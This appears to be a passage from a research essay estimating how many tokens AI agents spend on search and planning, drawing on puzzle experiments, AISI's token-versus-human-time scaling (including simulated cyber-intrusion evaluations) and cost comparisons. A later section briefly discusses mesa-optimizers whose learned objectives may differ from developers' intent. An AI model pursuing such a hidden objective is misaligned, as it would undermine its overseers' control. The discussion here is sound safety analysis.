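A transformer can take far more steps if a program manages its memory. Futuhi and Sturtevant trained small transformers to carry out one instruction at a time. For the Tower of Hanoi, each instruction is to move either one disk or a pile of disks. The model breaks an instruction to move a pile into three smaller instructions. The program keeps the unfinished instructions in a stack and shows the model only the top one. This system solved puzzles with up to 20 disks, the largest of which takes about a million moves.

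Even a 50% chance of success over that many moves requires an error rate below one in a million per move. The model can achieve this because its input doesn't include the growing history. With 20 disks and three pegs, there are at most 240 different instructions, and the model always gives the same answer to the same instruction. Once it has learned the correct answer to each, it makes no errors, however long the plan is. The model learned the procedure in training, so it doesn't search for the solution. But the result suggests that the limit of 19 to 31 steps comes largely from making one model keep track of everything in a single long text.

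### Writing a plan, a description or a program

A model can describe the problem in a formal language, usually PDDL, and let a classical planner solve it instead of writing the plan itself. A PDDL problem file lists the objects, the facts that are true at the start and the facts that should be true at the end. If the problem is regular, the model can write a short program that generates this file.

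The three options differ greatly in how many tokens they take as the problem grows. For the Tower of Hanoi, a PDDL file has to list which disk lies on which and which objects are smaller than which others. The table assumes ten tokens for each fact or move and 300 for a program:

| What the model writes | Tokens for 10 disks | Tokens for 20 disks |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | 10,000 | 10 million |
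| A PDDL file | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| A program that generates the PDDL file | 300 | 300 |

Jiang and colleagues compared all three options on other puzzles. With randomly arranged blocks, Gemini 3 Flash wrote correct PDDL files for every problem up to 100 blocks. Qwen's files were correct more than 70% of the time up to 80 blocks, but only 30% of the time at 100. When Qwen translated the problem one sentence at a time, all of its files were correct even at 100 blocks.

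They then tested the models on problems whose short descriptions stand for very many facts, such as 10,000 blocks with all the even-numbered ones in one stack. Writing PDDL files directly became harder, but Gemini and DeepSeek wrote correct programs to generate the files at every size in the main test. On large problems about lifts and serving sandwiches to children, DeepSeek used 1.5 to nearly 4 times as many reasoning tokens to write a PDDL file directly as to write a program. The number of tokens needed for a program changed little as the problems grew.

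These percentages measure how often the description was correct. The classical planner often ran out of time on the large problems, so Jiang and colleagues compared the files with correct ones instead of running the planner on them. An agent that needs a plan also has to wait for the planner, whose search can still grow exponentially however the model describes the problem.

How much a planner helps also depends on what the model gets wrong without one. When Guo and colleagues gave their twelve models a breadth-first search program, accuracy on puzzles with more than 20 swaps rose from 17–42% to 76–94%. The remaining failures occurred when models passed the problem to the program incorrectly or miscopied the result. The program always gave a correct answer, so less reliable tools would help less.

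Monti and colleagues saw only a modest improvement when they gave GPT-5-mini a planner for the Sokoban corridors. A planner can take over the search and state tracking, but it can't correct a miscount in the problem description. Only seven errors in 320 runs came from invalid PDDL. More often, the PDDL was valid but described a corridor of the wrong length, so the planner solved the wrong problem.

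### Tokens against expansions per second

When a problem does need search, ordinary programs are enormously faster. Korf, Reid and Edelkamp's estimate of 50,000 years for the 24-tile puzzle implies about 7.6 million nodes per second on a workstation from around 2001. A planner that accepts any PDDL file would be slower than their program, which only had to handle sliding tiles. Guo and colleagues say that breadth-first search solves their swapping puzzles in under 0.1 seconds. If it visits all 40,320 orders of eight items in that time, it handles at least 400,000 states per second. (This can't apply to all their puzzles, since 16 items have about 2 × 10^13 orders.)

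A language model that writes 35 tokens per second and uses 100 tokens to expand a node takes about three seconds per node. Korf, Reid and Edelkamp's program would expand about 22 million nodes in that time. The difference in cost is larger. At $60 per million tokens, a dollar pays for 167 expansions by the language model, while the program would expand 27 billion nodes for the same amount on a computer that costs a dollar an hour.

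To make up for being 22 million times slower than a search program, the model has to use its knowledge to cut the search depth by about seven steps if there are ten options per step, or about 15 if there are three. On Bohnet and colleagues' towers, its knowledge saved far more than that, because the model knew a procedure that required no search. On puzzles where the model knows no such procedure, an agent that can run code does better to write a description of the puzzle and have a program do the search.

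## How many tokens real agent tasks take

Researchers measure the size of a task like repairing a large program by the time a skilled person needs for it, and compare that time with the number of tokens an agent uses. They cannot calculate the number of states or the length of the shortest plan, as they can for a puzzle, because there is no complete list of the task's states or actions.

### Tokens against human time

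The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made this comparison in *More compute, more capability* (2026). It used 211 software tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, and 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks, in which the agent must break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. The software data cover 20 models released from March 2023 to December 2025, and the cyber data cover 11 models released from April 2025 to April 2026. For each task, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens, whichever model produced it.

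These counts are much larger than the amount of text the agents write. AISI's token budgets cover input, output and reasoning (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). The agent's history therefore counts again each time the model rereads it.

AISI reports a power law, which one can write as

tokens = A · (human time)^x

with x between roughly 0.7 and 1.0. If x is 1, a task that takes a person twice as long takes an agent twice as many tokens. If x is 0.7, it takes 1.6 times as many.

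AISI also says that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. These figures don't match the exponent. From a minute to an hour, the time grows 60-fold and the tokens about 1,000-fold, which gives an x of 1.7. From an hour to a 40-hour week, x is 1.9. Even if the one-minute task takes 9,000 tokens and the week's work only 1 billion, x is about 1.5.

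AISI's caption describes tokens plotted against human time, which normally puts tokens on the vertical axis, but the axes remain unconfirmed because AISI described the paper containing the fit as forthcoming. If AISI instead fitted human time to tokens, tokens would grow with human time to the power of 1.0 to 1.4 (1/1.0 to 1/0.7), and even 1.4 would be too low for the round figures. *Think Fast* (2026) fits human time to tokens with a slope of 0.85, so ten times as much human time goes with about 15 times as many reasoning tokens.

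The choice makes a large difference for long tasks. The table assumes 2 million tokens for an hour of human work:

| Exponent x | One minute | One hour | Eight hours | 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 110,000 | 2 million | 9 million | 26 million |
| 1.0 | 33,000 | 2 million | 16 million | 80 million |
| 1.4 (axes swapped) | 6,000 | 2 million | 39 million | 390 million |
| 1.8 (from the round figures) | 1,300 | 2 million | 84 million | 1.5 billion |

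One of AISI's tests helps to choose between them. "The Last Ones" is a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. If an hour-long task takes at least a million, as AISI says, x is about 1.1 or less. Although this is only one task, it supports the stated exponent, with tokens as the quantity that depends on human time. It also makes "billions" look too high as an estimate of the fewest tokens a successful run needs for a week-long task. A reasonable rough estimate is 1 to 2 million tokens per hour of human work, with much more uncertainty beyond 20 hours.

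The time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how many tokens an agent will use on that task. Bai and colleagues compared agents' token use with experts' time estimates for 500 software repairs and found a rank correlation of only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. Of the repairs estimated to take a person less than 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average repair estimated to take over an hour. Most of these tasks fall within a fairly narrow range of lengths, so differences between agents and people can easily hide the tendency for longer tasks to use more tokens. AISI's data cover a wider range of lengths and include only the runs that used the fewest tokens.

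Token use also depends on the model. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026), ten models attempted the same ten cyber challenges and used between 8.8 million and 58.1 million tokens per run. The best model used fewer tokens than several weaker ones. *RoboARC* (2026) shows a similar pattern on robot puzzles. Claude Opus 5.5 used a median of 21 million tokens per trial, while Kimi 3.1 Pro used about 113 million and solved only 31% of the puzzles. An agent that makes poor choices can use many tokens recovering from them.

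### What larger budgets bought

McFadyen and colleagues gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger budgets than usual. When an agent's history passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary and carried on. It could also submit new answers after its first one. The table shows the average gain over the usual budget, or over the top of the usual range:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget | Larger budget | Gain in percentage points |
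|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repairs | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench | Work in a terminal | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small because their usual budgets were already large. Increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised software scores by about 25%, according to AISI, and scores on mathematics and academic questions by about 22%. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems.

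Agents continued to improve on cyber tasks at larger token budgets. About 8% of AISI's tasks took at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took up to 50 million. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% on two simulated networks.

The budget therefore affects a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. With 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would complete 80% of cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. For the best models in the later study, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to 14 hours. The upward trend in time horizons across models released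 over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

The largest token budget AISI mentions is for MirrorCode, Epoch AI's test of whether agents can rebuild existing software from scratch. One recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks, and it got further than its predecessors. This is probably closer to what a difficult long project takes than the successful runs that used the fewest tokens, but it is an upper limit for one model, so it doesn't give a rate per hour.

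Agents' success rates typically rise by a similar amount each time the token budget is multiplied by ten, as playing strength does when chess and Go networks search more. But success rates can follow this pattern without any search. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of tasks that take people 1 to 10, 10 to 100, and 100 to 1,000 minutes. If the tokens a task needs are proportional to the time a person takes, each tenfold increase in the budget gives the agent enough tokens for another of these groups.

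*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues) provides some support for this explanation. The paper reports that the number of tokens an agent needs to solve a given task varies little between successful runs. A smooth curve for a whole benchmark can therefore come from many tasks that each become solvable at a fairly definite token budget.

Returns from additional tokens eventually diminish. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that most models stopped improving far below their token limits. But Ruiloba Portilla found that the largest useful budget grew over time on most benchmarks. When McFadyen and colleagues ran models without feedback on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, 92% to 100% of runs ended with tokens left because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer.

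*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares agents with solving the problem several times independently and keeping the best result. On four benchmarks of open-ended problems, once agents had summarised their history a few times, they improved no faster than repeated independent attempts did. Expert programmers in contests with the same kind of problem improved faster the longer they worked. An agent with ten times the budget may therefore produce something more like ten short attempts than one long, well-planned project.

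### What near-proportional growth shows

If agents examined every possible plan, their token use would grow far faster with task length than AISI found. Suppose an hour of work involves ten decisions with three options each. There are 59,049 possible plans for one hour and about 3.5 billion for two. Doubling the task length would therefore multiply the search by 59,049, whereas AISI's exponents imply that it multiplies token use by at most 2, or by 2.7 if the axes are swapped. Agents must be using learned judgement to reject most plans without examining them, as the models did on regular block puzzles.

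Agents could still search a short way ahead. Looking three decisions ahead with three options at each takes about 27 expansions, or 2,700 tokens at 100 tokens per expansion. An agent that does this at every decision uses tokens in proportion to the number of decisions. We would also expect proportional growth if agents divided long tasks into subgoals of similar size, so we can't tell from it which of these methods an agent uses.

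An exponent above 1 wouldn't prove that agents search more on longer tasks either, because rereading the history can have the same effect. The 30-turn agent described earlier processed 900,000 input tokens. Doubling its run to 60 similar turns would quadruple that to 3.6 million. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) also finds that an agent's cost grows faster than its number of calls to the model. Once the agent starts summarising its history, the cost per turn stops rising, and the total grows roughly in proportion to the number of turns.

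More fundamentally, comparing tokens with human time doesn't show how search grows with the number of steps in a plan. People also search, and the hours they spend on dead ends count towards the length of the task. If a problem takes people exponentially longer as its plan gets longer, an agent whose token use is proportional to human time will also need exponentially more tokens. AISI's result shows only that, on the tasks agents solve, their search doesn't grow faster than people's.

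### The tasks that are missing

AISI's fit includes only tasks that at least one agent solved, which could make token use seem to grow in proportion to human time even if it grows exponentially on some tasks. Suppose routine tasks take 1 million tokens per hour of human work, while tasks that need a lot of search take 3 million for one hour, 9 million for two, 27 million for three, and so on. With a budget of 50 million tokens, agents can solve routine tasks of up to 50 hours but search-heavy tasks of only up to about three and a half hours, so every task in the data longer than that will be routine.

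Counting only the run that used the fewest tokens can leave out the tokens spent on search, even for tasks that agents do solve. Suppose a program has ten possible repairs, only one of which works, and each takes 1 million tokens to try. An agent that tries them in random order uses 5.5 million tokens on average. But in 20 independent runs, there is an 88% chance that at least one starts with the right repair, and the task would then be recorded as taking 1 million. AISI argues that the trend in the lowest-token runs reflects the work a task requires rather than inefficiency. That is reasonable for the minimum an agent could use, but a deployed agent also has to spend tokens finding out which approach works.

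Jorgensen and colleagues found that successful runs differ little in length, whereas luck on this scale would make them differ widely. So for solved tasks, counting only the run that used the fewest tokens probably doesn't leave out much random trial and error. The finding doesn't cover unsolved tasks, which may include most of the problems where judgement fails and the agent would have to search.

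Failed runs also add to the expected number of tokens. Suppose each attempt takes 1 million tokens per hour the task would take a human, and the chance of success halves with every two hours of task length. An attempt at an eight-hour task takes 8 million tokens, but only one in 16 succeeds, so the expected total is 128 million. For a 20-hour task it is about 20 billion. The expected total in this example grows exponentially with task length, even though the tokens per attempt grow only linearly. An agent that notices and corrects its mistakes needs far fewer tokens, because it doesn't have to start again.

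### Why feedback matters

An agent with reliable feedback can correct one decision at a time. If a task involves ten decisions with three options each, an agent that learns only at the end whether everything works may have to test up to 59,049 complete plans. An agent that can test whether each choice is right before making the next one needs at most 30 attempts. Real software falls between these two cases, because running the code shows that something is wrong but not always which decision caused it.

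*Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested the effect with Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 difficult programming tasks:

| Method | Solved with 1,000 tokens | Solved with 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 60% | 73% |
| Best of several independent attempts | 80% | 78% |
| One agent that revises after feedback | 58% | 93% |
| A proposer and a reviewer, with feedback | 62% | 91% |

Feedback didn't help at the smallest budget, probably because the agent had too few tokens left to act on it. With 20,000 tokens, the methods that used feedback solved nearly all the tasks, while the other two levelled off well below that. Although there were few tasks, the differences at 5,000 tokens are large.

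McFadyen and colleagues compared runs in which the model was told whether each answer was correct with runs in which it wasn't. On Humanity's Last Exam, where models had no tools, further attempts added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. The feedback helped less on SWE-Bench Pro and made no statistically significant difference on TerminalBench or FrontierMath, where agents could already run code. The larger gain on the exam requires someone to know the right answer, which is rare when people use an agent for real work.

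Extra tokens helped little on HealthBench, where models write medical advice without tools or useful feedback and another model grades it against criteria written by physicians. All six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI attributes such plateaus to agents having no way to check their work, but McFadyen and colleagues point out that limited medical knowledge, the grader or their own set-up could also be responsible. When models could resubmit, they did find better answers but often replaced them with worse ones.

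Making several attempts helps little if the agent can't recognise the best one. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organising scattered information, ran GPT-5.6 Terra three times on each task. Combining the three results by consensus or majority vote took three times as many tokens and changed the average score by less than a point. Choosing the best result using the reference answers would have added 4.5 points. Increasing the model's reasoning effort didn't raise the average score either.

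### What an hour of work costs

Toby Ord compares the costs of AI agents and people in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025). He uses METR's chart to find the cost for a model to reach a given 50% time horizon, then divides it by the length of the horizon to get a cost per hour of human work. In the same chart, a software engineer costs about $120 an hour.

Each model's hourly cost is lowest at a certain task length, which Ord calls its sweet spot. Up to that point, 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by more than 10%. Beyond it, the horizon grows more slowly than the spending until it hardly grows at all. Grok 4 costs $0.40 an hour at its sweet spot and $13 where its final plateau begins. Between the same two points, the hourly cost of OpenAI's o3 rises from $40 to $350, which is well above the engineer's.

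GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks. The cost per task therefore rises from about $10 to $240, a 25-fold increase for tasks less than three times as long. AISI's exponents would give an increase of about three times at most, but AISI counts tokens in the cheapest successful run. Ord measures what it takes to succeed half the time, and near a model's limit most extra spending goes to attempts that fail.

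Ord also finds that models with longer horizons tend to cost more per hour, even at their sweet spots. If longer tasks only required more work, the total cost would rise but the hourly cost would stay the same. He considers the higher hourly cost moderate evidence that part of the growth in time horizons comes from spending that few users could afford. However, the sample is small, and Ord suspects that METR's estimated prices for OpenAI's reasoning models were several times too high. Prices for a given level of performance have also kept falling.

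At the Opus 4.7 prices used earlier, with 25 input tokens for each output token, a million total tokens cost about $2.30. If an agent uses 2 million tokens to do an hour of human work, that work costs less than $5, compared with $120 for the engineer. On long tasks, failures can make the agent more expensive than the engineer. In the example where the chance of success halves every two hours, the agent is cheaper per completed task only up to about 11 hours of human work.

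The model with the lowest token prices isn't always the cheapest per task. In *OpenRUA* (2026), where agents controlled robots, a successful task cost $11.20, $18.90 or $93.30 depending on the model, and the $11.20 model did not have the lowest token prices.

Work that can always be improved further, such as making a program faster, has no fixed task length to divide by, so METR (2026) suggests measuring how much each additional dollar achieves. In METR's test of this idea, The Decoder reports, six models each had up to $10,000 to speed up a highly optimised program. METR estimated that people would need about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each further 1% speedup. The agents became more expensive than people after spending between $0 and $3,300, although METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

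## Comparing budget with cost: a worked estimate

Suppose an agent can write 5 million tokens a day, the amount Epoch AI calculates for $300 of Claude Opus 4.7, and uses all of them for deliberation. If each alternative takes 200 tokens, enough for a short paragraph about an action and its likely result, the agent can consider 25,000 alternatives a day. In an exhaustive search, that is enough to plan 4.4 steps ahead with ten options at each step, or 9.2 steps with three.

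An agent with good judgement can skip most options. An effective branching factor of 1.2 means roughly that it considers a second option at one step in five. The same formula then gives 55.5 steps, but this is too high. The formula counts only the last level of the search tree, and at 1.2 the earlier levels contain most of the nodes. A tree with 25,000 nodes would be about 46 levels deep. The simpler formula is still good enough to compare how much each assumption matters:

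| Change to the estimate | Ten options | Three options | Effective branching factor of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 9.2 | 55.5 |
| 1 million tokens a day | 3.7 | 7.8 | 46.7 |
| 2,000 tokens per alternative | 3.4 | 7.1 | 42.9 |
| Branching factor 20% higher | 4.1 | 7.9 | 27.8 |
| Branching factor twice as high | 3.4 | 5.7 | 11.6 |

The figure of 1 million tokens is Epoch AI's estimate of what the average Meta employee uses. With ten options per step, using 1 million instead of 5 million reduces the planning depth by less than one step. Doubling the branching factor from ten reduces depth as much as a tenfold increase in tokens per alternative, and at a branching factor of 1.2, a 20% increase in that factor halves the depth. The branching factor is also the hardest quantity to measure, because an agent's log records how many tokens it wrote but not how many options it weighed. Reducing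 the options from ten to five adds 1.9 steps, which would take 78 times as many tokens if the agent still weighed ten.

*LoLBench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar contrast in coding agents, which it tests on 100 proposals for large changes to software such as Python and Kubernetes. Claude Opus 5 solved 14 of them in Anthropic's program Claude Code. It also solved 14 in a simpler program, mini-SWE-agent, but wrote five times as many tokens. When Peng and colleagues gave it a list of files and interfaces from the correct solution, Opus 5 in Claude Code solved 34 and wrote slightly fewer tokens than it had without the list. The list gives away part of the answer, but mainly by narrowing down where to make changes, as a lower branching factor does.

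### What more tokens add

Each doubling of the budget adds 0.3 steps of planning depth with ten options per step, 0.6 with three, and 3.8 with a branching factor of 1.2. If existing agents received all of the 3.4-fold yearly growth in capacity, they could plan 0.5, 1.1 or 6.7 steps further each year, respectively. Doubling the depth requires 25,000 times as many tokens whatever the branching factor, which would take a little over eight years at that growth rate.

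The measured power law between tokens and human working time gives a very different forecast. AISI's figures count both input and output tokens, so the budget must too. With 25 input tokens for each output token, 5 million output tokens become 130 million in total. At 2 million tokens per hour of human work, that is enough for a task that takes a human 65 hours. Comparing only the 5 million output tokens with the power law would give 2.5 hours, which is too low by a factor of 26.

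| How tokens grow with task length | Task length for 130 million tokens | With 3.4 times as many tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent of 0.7 | 390 hours | 2,200 hours |
| Exponent of 1.0 | 65 hours | 220 hours |
| Exponent of 1.4 | 20 hours | 47 hours |
| Trend in the 80% time horizon | 26 hours | 58 hours |

The last row starts from the 14-hour horizon that AISI estimated for cyber tasks at 50 million tokens. That is seven times the horizon at a twentieth of that budget, so the required budget grows as the horizon to the power of about 1.5. This row is probably the most realistic for a deployed agent because it accounts for failed runs, while the other rows describe the cheapest successful run. But it rests on only two budgets, and every figure above about 20 hours is an extrapolation.

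So a year of growth adds half a step to a search with ten options, yet it more than doubles the length of task in the last row. The two forecasts differ because they hold different things fixed. If a task has n decisions and the agent looks L steps ahead at each one, it needs about

tokens = n · k · b^L

where k is the number of tokens per alternative. If L stays the same, tokens grow in proportion to the number of decisions, as in a power law with an exponent of 1. If the agent has to look ahead to the end of the task, L grows with the task and the tokens grow exponentially. With 3.4 times the budget, an agent can make 3.4 times as many decisions with the same look-ahead, or look half a step further at each of them.

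The power law is the better guide for tasks similar to ones agents already solve, especially when the agent can test its work along the way. The exponential formula is better when the consequences of an early choice appear only several steps later and the agent can't tell from tests or experience which choice is right.

Even one such choice can use most of a project's tokens. By the power law, a 40-hour project takes about 80 million tokens, less than a day's budget. But if the agent has to compare every eight-step plan with ten options per step at one point in the project, that search takes 20 billion output tokens, or 4,000 days of the budget. AISI's data don't show this because they include only tasks that some agent solved. The agent would need subgoals or a better heuristic to finish the project.

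### Subtracting execution

An agent also uses tokens to read files, write code and run tests. Peng and colleagues divided the tokens used by 28 agents, each a pairing of a model with a program that runs it, into five phases. Finding the relevant code took 52.4% of the uncached input tokens, testing took 26.4% and editing took 19.8%, which leaves about 1.4% for understanding the request and planning. Finding code took 45.4% of the output tokens and editing took 35.1%, which leaves about 19.5% for testing, understanding the request and planning.

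*Tokenomics* (Salim, Latendresse and colleagues, 2026) studied ChatDev, a system in which several agents play roles in a software company. Across 30 small projects using GPT-5, the design stage took 2.4% of all tokens and code review took 59.4%. However, the model reasoned in every stage, and reasoning made up 21.6% of all tokens, or about 47% of those the model wrote.

The share that counts as planning therefore depends mostly on how planning is defined. Counting only a labelled planning stage gives about 2%, but misses choices the agent makes while it reads or repairs code. Counting all reasoning gives about half, but includes working out what a file does or why a test failed. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026) reports that agents looking for security flaws used 60.4% of their tokens to understand code and reason about vulnerabilities. Only some of those tokens can have gone to comparing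 possible actions. A share of 10% is a reasonable middle value, close to the share of rounds that Bai and colleagues assigned to setup and planning.

| Planning share | Alternatives a day | Depth with ten options | Depth with three options | Depth at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25,000 | 4.4 | 9.2 | 55.5 |
| 47% | 11,750 | 4.1 | 8.5 | 51.4 |
| 10% | 2,500 | 3.4 | 7.1 | 42.9 |
| 2% | 500 | 2.7 | 5.7 | 34.1 |

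With ten options, even the lowest share reduces the depth by only 1.7 steps. It has a much larger effect on how many separate decisions the agent can think through.

### Careful decisions per day

An agent can leave routine choices to its policy and search only when a choice is important. Comparing three options three steps ahead takes 27 alternatives, or 5,400 tokens. With ten options, looking two steps ahead takes 20,000 tokens and looking three steps ahead takes 200,000. A budget of 5 million tokens then allows this many searches per day:

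| Planning share | Three options, three steps | Ten options, two steps | Ten options, three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 435 | 118 | 12 |
| 10% | 93 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 2% | 19 | 5 | 0.5 |

A plausible central estimate is 25 decisions a day, each with ten options and two steps of look-ahead. Opus 5 in Claude Code wrote about 910 tokens per turn in Peng and colleagues' test, so 5 million tokens would last about 5,500 turns. The agent would think carefully about one turn in 220 and leave the rest to its policy. With a planning share of 47%, it would think carefully about one turn in 47. The other agents wrote from 180 to 3,560 tokens per turn, so the number of turns varies a lot between agents.

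Opus 5 in Claude Code wrote an average of 151,500 tokens per task. A tenth of that gives a budget of about 15,000 tokens, which is slightly too small for one search with ten options and two steps. Human developers' solutions to these tasks changed 65 files on average.

The agent also needs to choose when to search. Paglieri and colleagues propose that it should make a new plan only when the expected improvement over its existing plan outweighs the added tokens, delay and unstable behaviour. The improvement tends to be larger when the old plan is out of date or something unexpected has happened. A coding agent might therefore search when it chooses a design and again when a test fails for no obvious reason. But if it used even 20 tokens per turn to decide whether to search, it would use 110,000 tokens a day on these checks, more than a fifth of a 500,000-token planning budget.

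### Does limited compute force agents to rely on habits?

An agent that can think through only one turn in 220 must make its other choices by habit, using the policy it learned in training. Training might still produce models that search, and *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) gives reasons for and against expecting this. The paper calls such a model a mesa-optimizer. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger explains that he and his coauthors count a system as an optimizer if it searches internally according to some objective. Whether a model is a mesa-optimizer matters for safety because its objective may differ from the one its developers intended.

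The argument for habits is that good actions can be found either during training or by the model as it runs. When developers use far more compute to train a model than to run it, Hubinger and colleagues expect most of the search to happen in training and to produce a network of "highly-tuned heuristics". Running a popular model for all its users can take as much compute as training it, but a single agent uses far less. The compute that trained GPT-3 would let it write 5 million tokens a day for 200,000 days.

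However, the best programs for chess, Go and shogi do search while they play. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that search pays in these games because positions are varied and branch in many directions. Search only has to find a good action for the current position, while training has to find habits that work in all of them. They express this with a simple model, in which the optimization available for each situation is

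(P − f(x))/N + x

Here P is the optimization that training provides, N is the number of situations that each need a different policy, and x is the optimization the model does itself by searching. Teaching the model to search that well uses up f(x) of P. Optimization is measured in bits. Each bit halves the set of possibilities, so choosing the best of about 1,000 random candidates takes 10 bits.

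Suppose training provides 10,000 bits, and teaching the model to search takes 1,000 of them. With 10 situations, a model that learns only habits gets 1,000 bits per situation. A model that also learns to search gets 900 bits per situation from habits and x = 10 from search, for a total of 910, so search isn't worth learning. With 1,000 situations, habits alone provide 10 bits per situation, while habits and search together provide 9 + 10 = 19.

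Hubinger and colleagues note that x has an upper limit because the trained model has only so much computing power. In the estimate here, 25,000 alternatives are worth at most 14.6 bits if the agent uses them all on one decision, and 100 alternatives are worth 6.6. Whether that limit rules out search depends on N. With the same invented figures, learning to search costs each situation 1,000/N bits of habit:

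- With 10 situations, the cost is 100 bits, and no search within the day's budget is worth it.
- With 100 situations, the cost is 10 bits, so search pays only if the agent can compare more than about 1,000 alternatives per decision.
- With 1,000 situations, the cost is 1 bit, so search pays as soon as the agent can compare more than two.

When compute is limited, habits therefore work better if situations are few and similar, but a small amount of search can still be worthwhile if they are varied. Search is probably less useful in language models than the model suggests, because the model treats every situation as needing a completely different policy. In practice, a habit such as reading an error message before editing the code helps with many tasks. Hubinger and colleagues themselves call it a toy model with questionable assumptions.

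They also give a reason training might produce search even when situations aren't varied. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and a general method for finding a way through mazes can be simpler than a long list of turns for one maze. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* points out that many short programs are powerful optimizers because they can use vast amounts of compute. A limit on running time makes such programs less useful. Training may also fail to find a search method because it proceeds by small improvements, and a partly formed search method may not improve performance.

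A habit can also store the result of an earlier search. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a search that used 1.87 billion tokens to produce programs, which three models then reused. On simulated customer-service tasks, the models wrote 2,300 to 4,000 tokens per task without the programs and 1,300 to 2,200 with them. But their input rose from 46,000–77,000 tokens to about 250,000. An agent that relies on stored results can therefore deliberate less but process more tokens overall.

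### Checking someone else's estimate

Small differences in definition can change an estimate of this kind more than years of growth in computing. These checks catch the most common problems:

- Find out which tokens the budget includes. Input can outnumber output by 25 to 1 or more, and *FlowPlan* (2026) notes that caching lowers the price of repeated input but not the number of tokens the model processes.
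- Convert all limits to the same unit. McFadyen and colleagues found that published tests state their limits in output tokens, turns or minutes.
- Ask whether the branching factor counts every possible action or only those the agent seriously considers, then double it. If the conclusion changes, it needs better evidence about the branching factor than about the token budget.
- Check whether the estimate counts sequences of actions or distinct states. If many sequences lead to the same state, b^d can be far too high.
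- Look for the share of tokens that goes to planning, and for how the estimate defines planning. A labelled planning stage and all reasoning can differ by a factor of more than 20.
- Ask whether the token count comes from the cheapest successful run, an average run or all runs including failures. Bai and colleagues found that runs on the same task can differ by a factor of up to 30, and that the most expensive runs were not the most accurate.
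- Don't rely on an agent's own forecast of its token use. In the same study, forecasts had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use and were usually too low.
- Compare models at the same budgets, and check whether their scores were still rising at the largest one. If they were, McFadyen and colleagues warn, the test has measured only part of what the models can do.
- Check whether a forecast goes beyond the longest tasks in its data, and whether it assumes that agents will get all the new computing capacity without having to share it with more users.

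## Where the estimate fails when agents vary their own effort

The average number of tokens per task doesn't limit how many an agent can use on a single task. Suppose an agent averages 100,000 tokens per task over 100 tasks, or 10 million in total. If 95 of them use 10,000 tokens each, 9.05 million remain, and the other five can use 1.81 million each.

That is 18 times the average. In an exhaustive search, a factor of 18 adds only 2.6 steps of planning depth with three options per step, and 1.3 with ten. But where token use grows in proportion to task length, the same factor is enough for a task 18 times as long.

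The same arithmetic applies to decisions within a task. The 30-turn agent described earlier has 6,000 thinking tokens, enough to consider one alternative per turn. If it uses 20 tokens on each of 29 routine turns, it has 5,420 left for the remaining turn, enough to compare three options at each step, looking three steps ahead.

Researchers often define budgets as averages. *SETS* (2025), a paper on models that check and correct their own answers, measures compute as the average amount used per input, for example in output tokens. An average is reasonable for comparing how much compute two methods use over a whole test, but methods with the same average can differ greatly in the maximum they use on a single question.

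### The value of thinking further

The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the agent's decision minus the cost of computing. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this idea in *Do the Right Thing* (1991), and it grew into the field of rational metareasoning.

Suppose an agent has to choose between two repairs to a program. Repair A is worth $10. Repair B is equally likely to be worth $4 or $12, so its expected value is $8 and the agent would choose A. With another 10,000 tokens of reasoning, which cost $0.60 at the Opus price used earlier, it could find out what B is worth. It would then switch to B and gain $2 if B is worth $12, and otherwise stay with A and gain nothing. The expected improvement is $1, so the computation has a value of $0.40 after subtracting its cost, and the agent should think. If the reasoning took 20,000 tokens, it would cost $1.20, and the agent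 should choose A immediately.

If A were worth $13, thinking about B would be worthless even if the agent were still uncertain about B's value, because nothing it could learn would change its choice.

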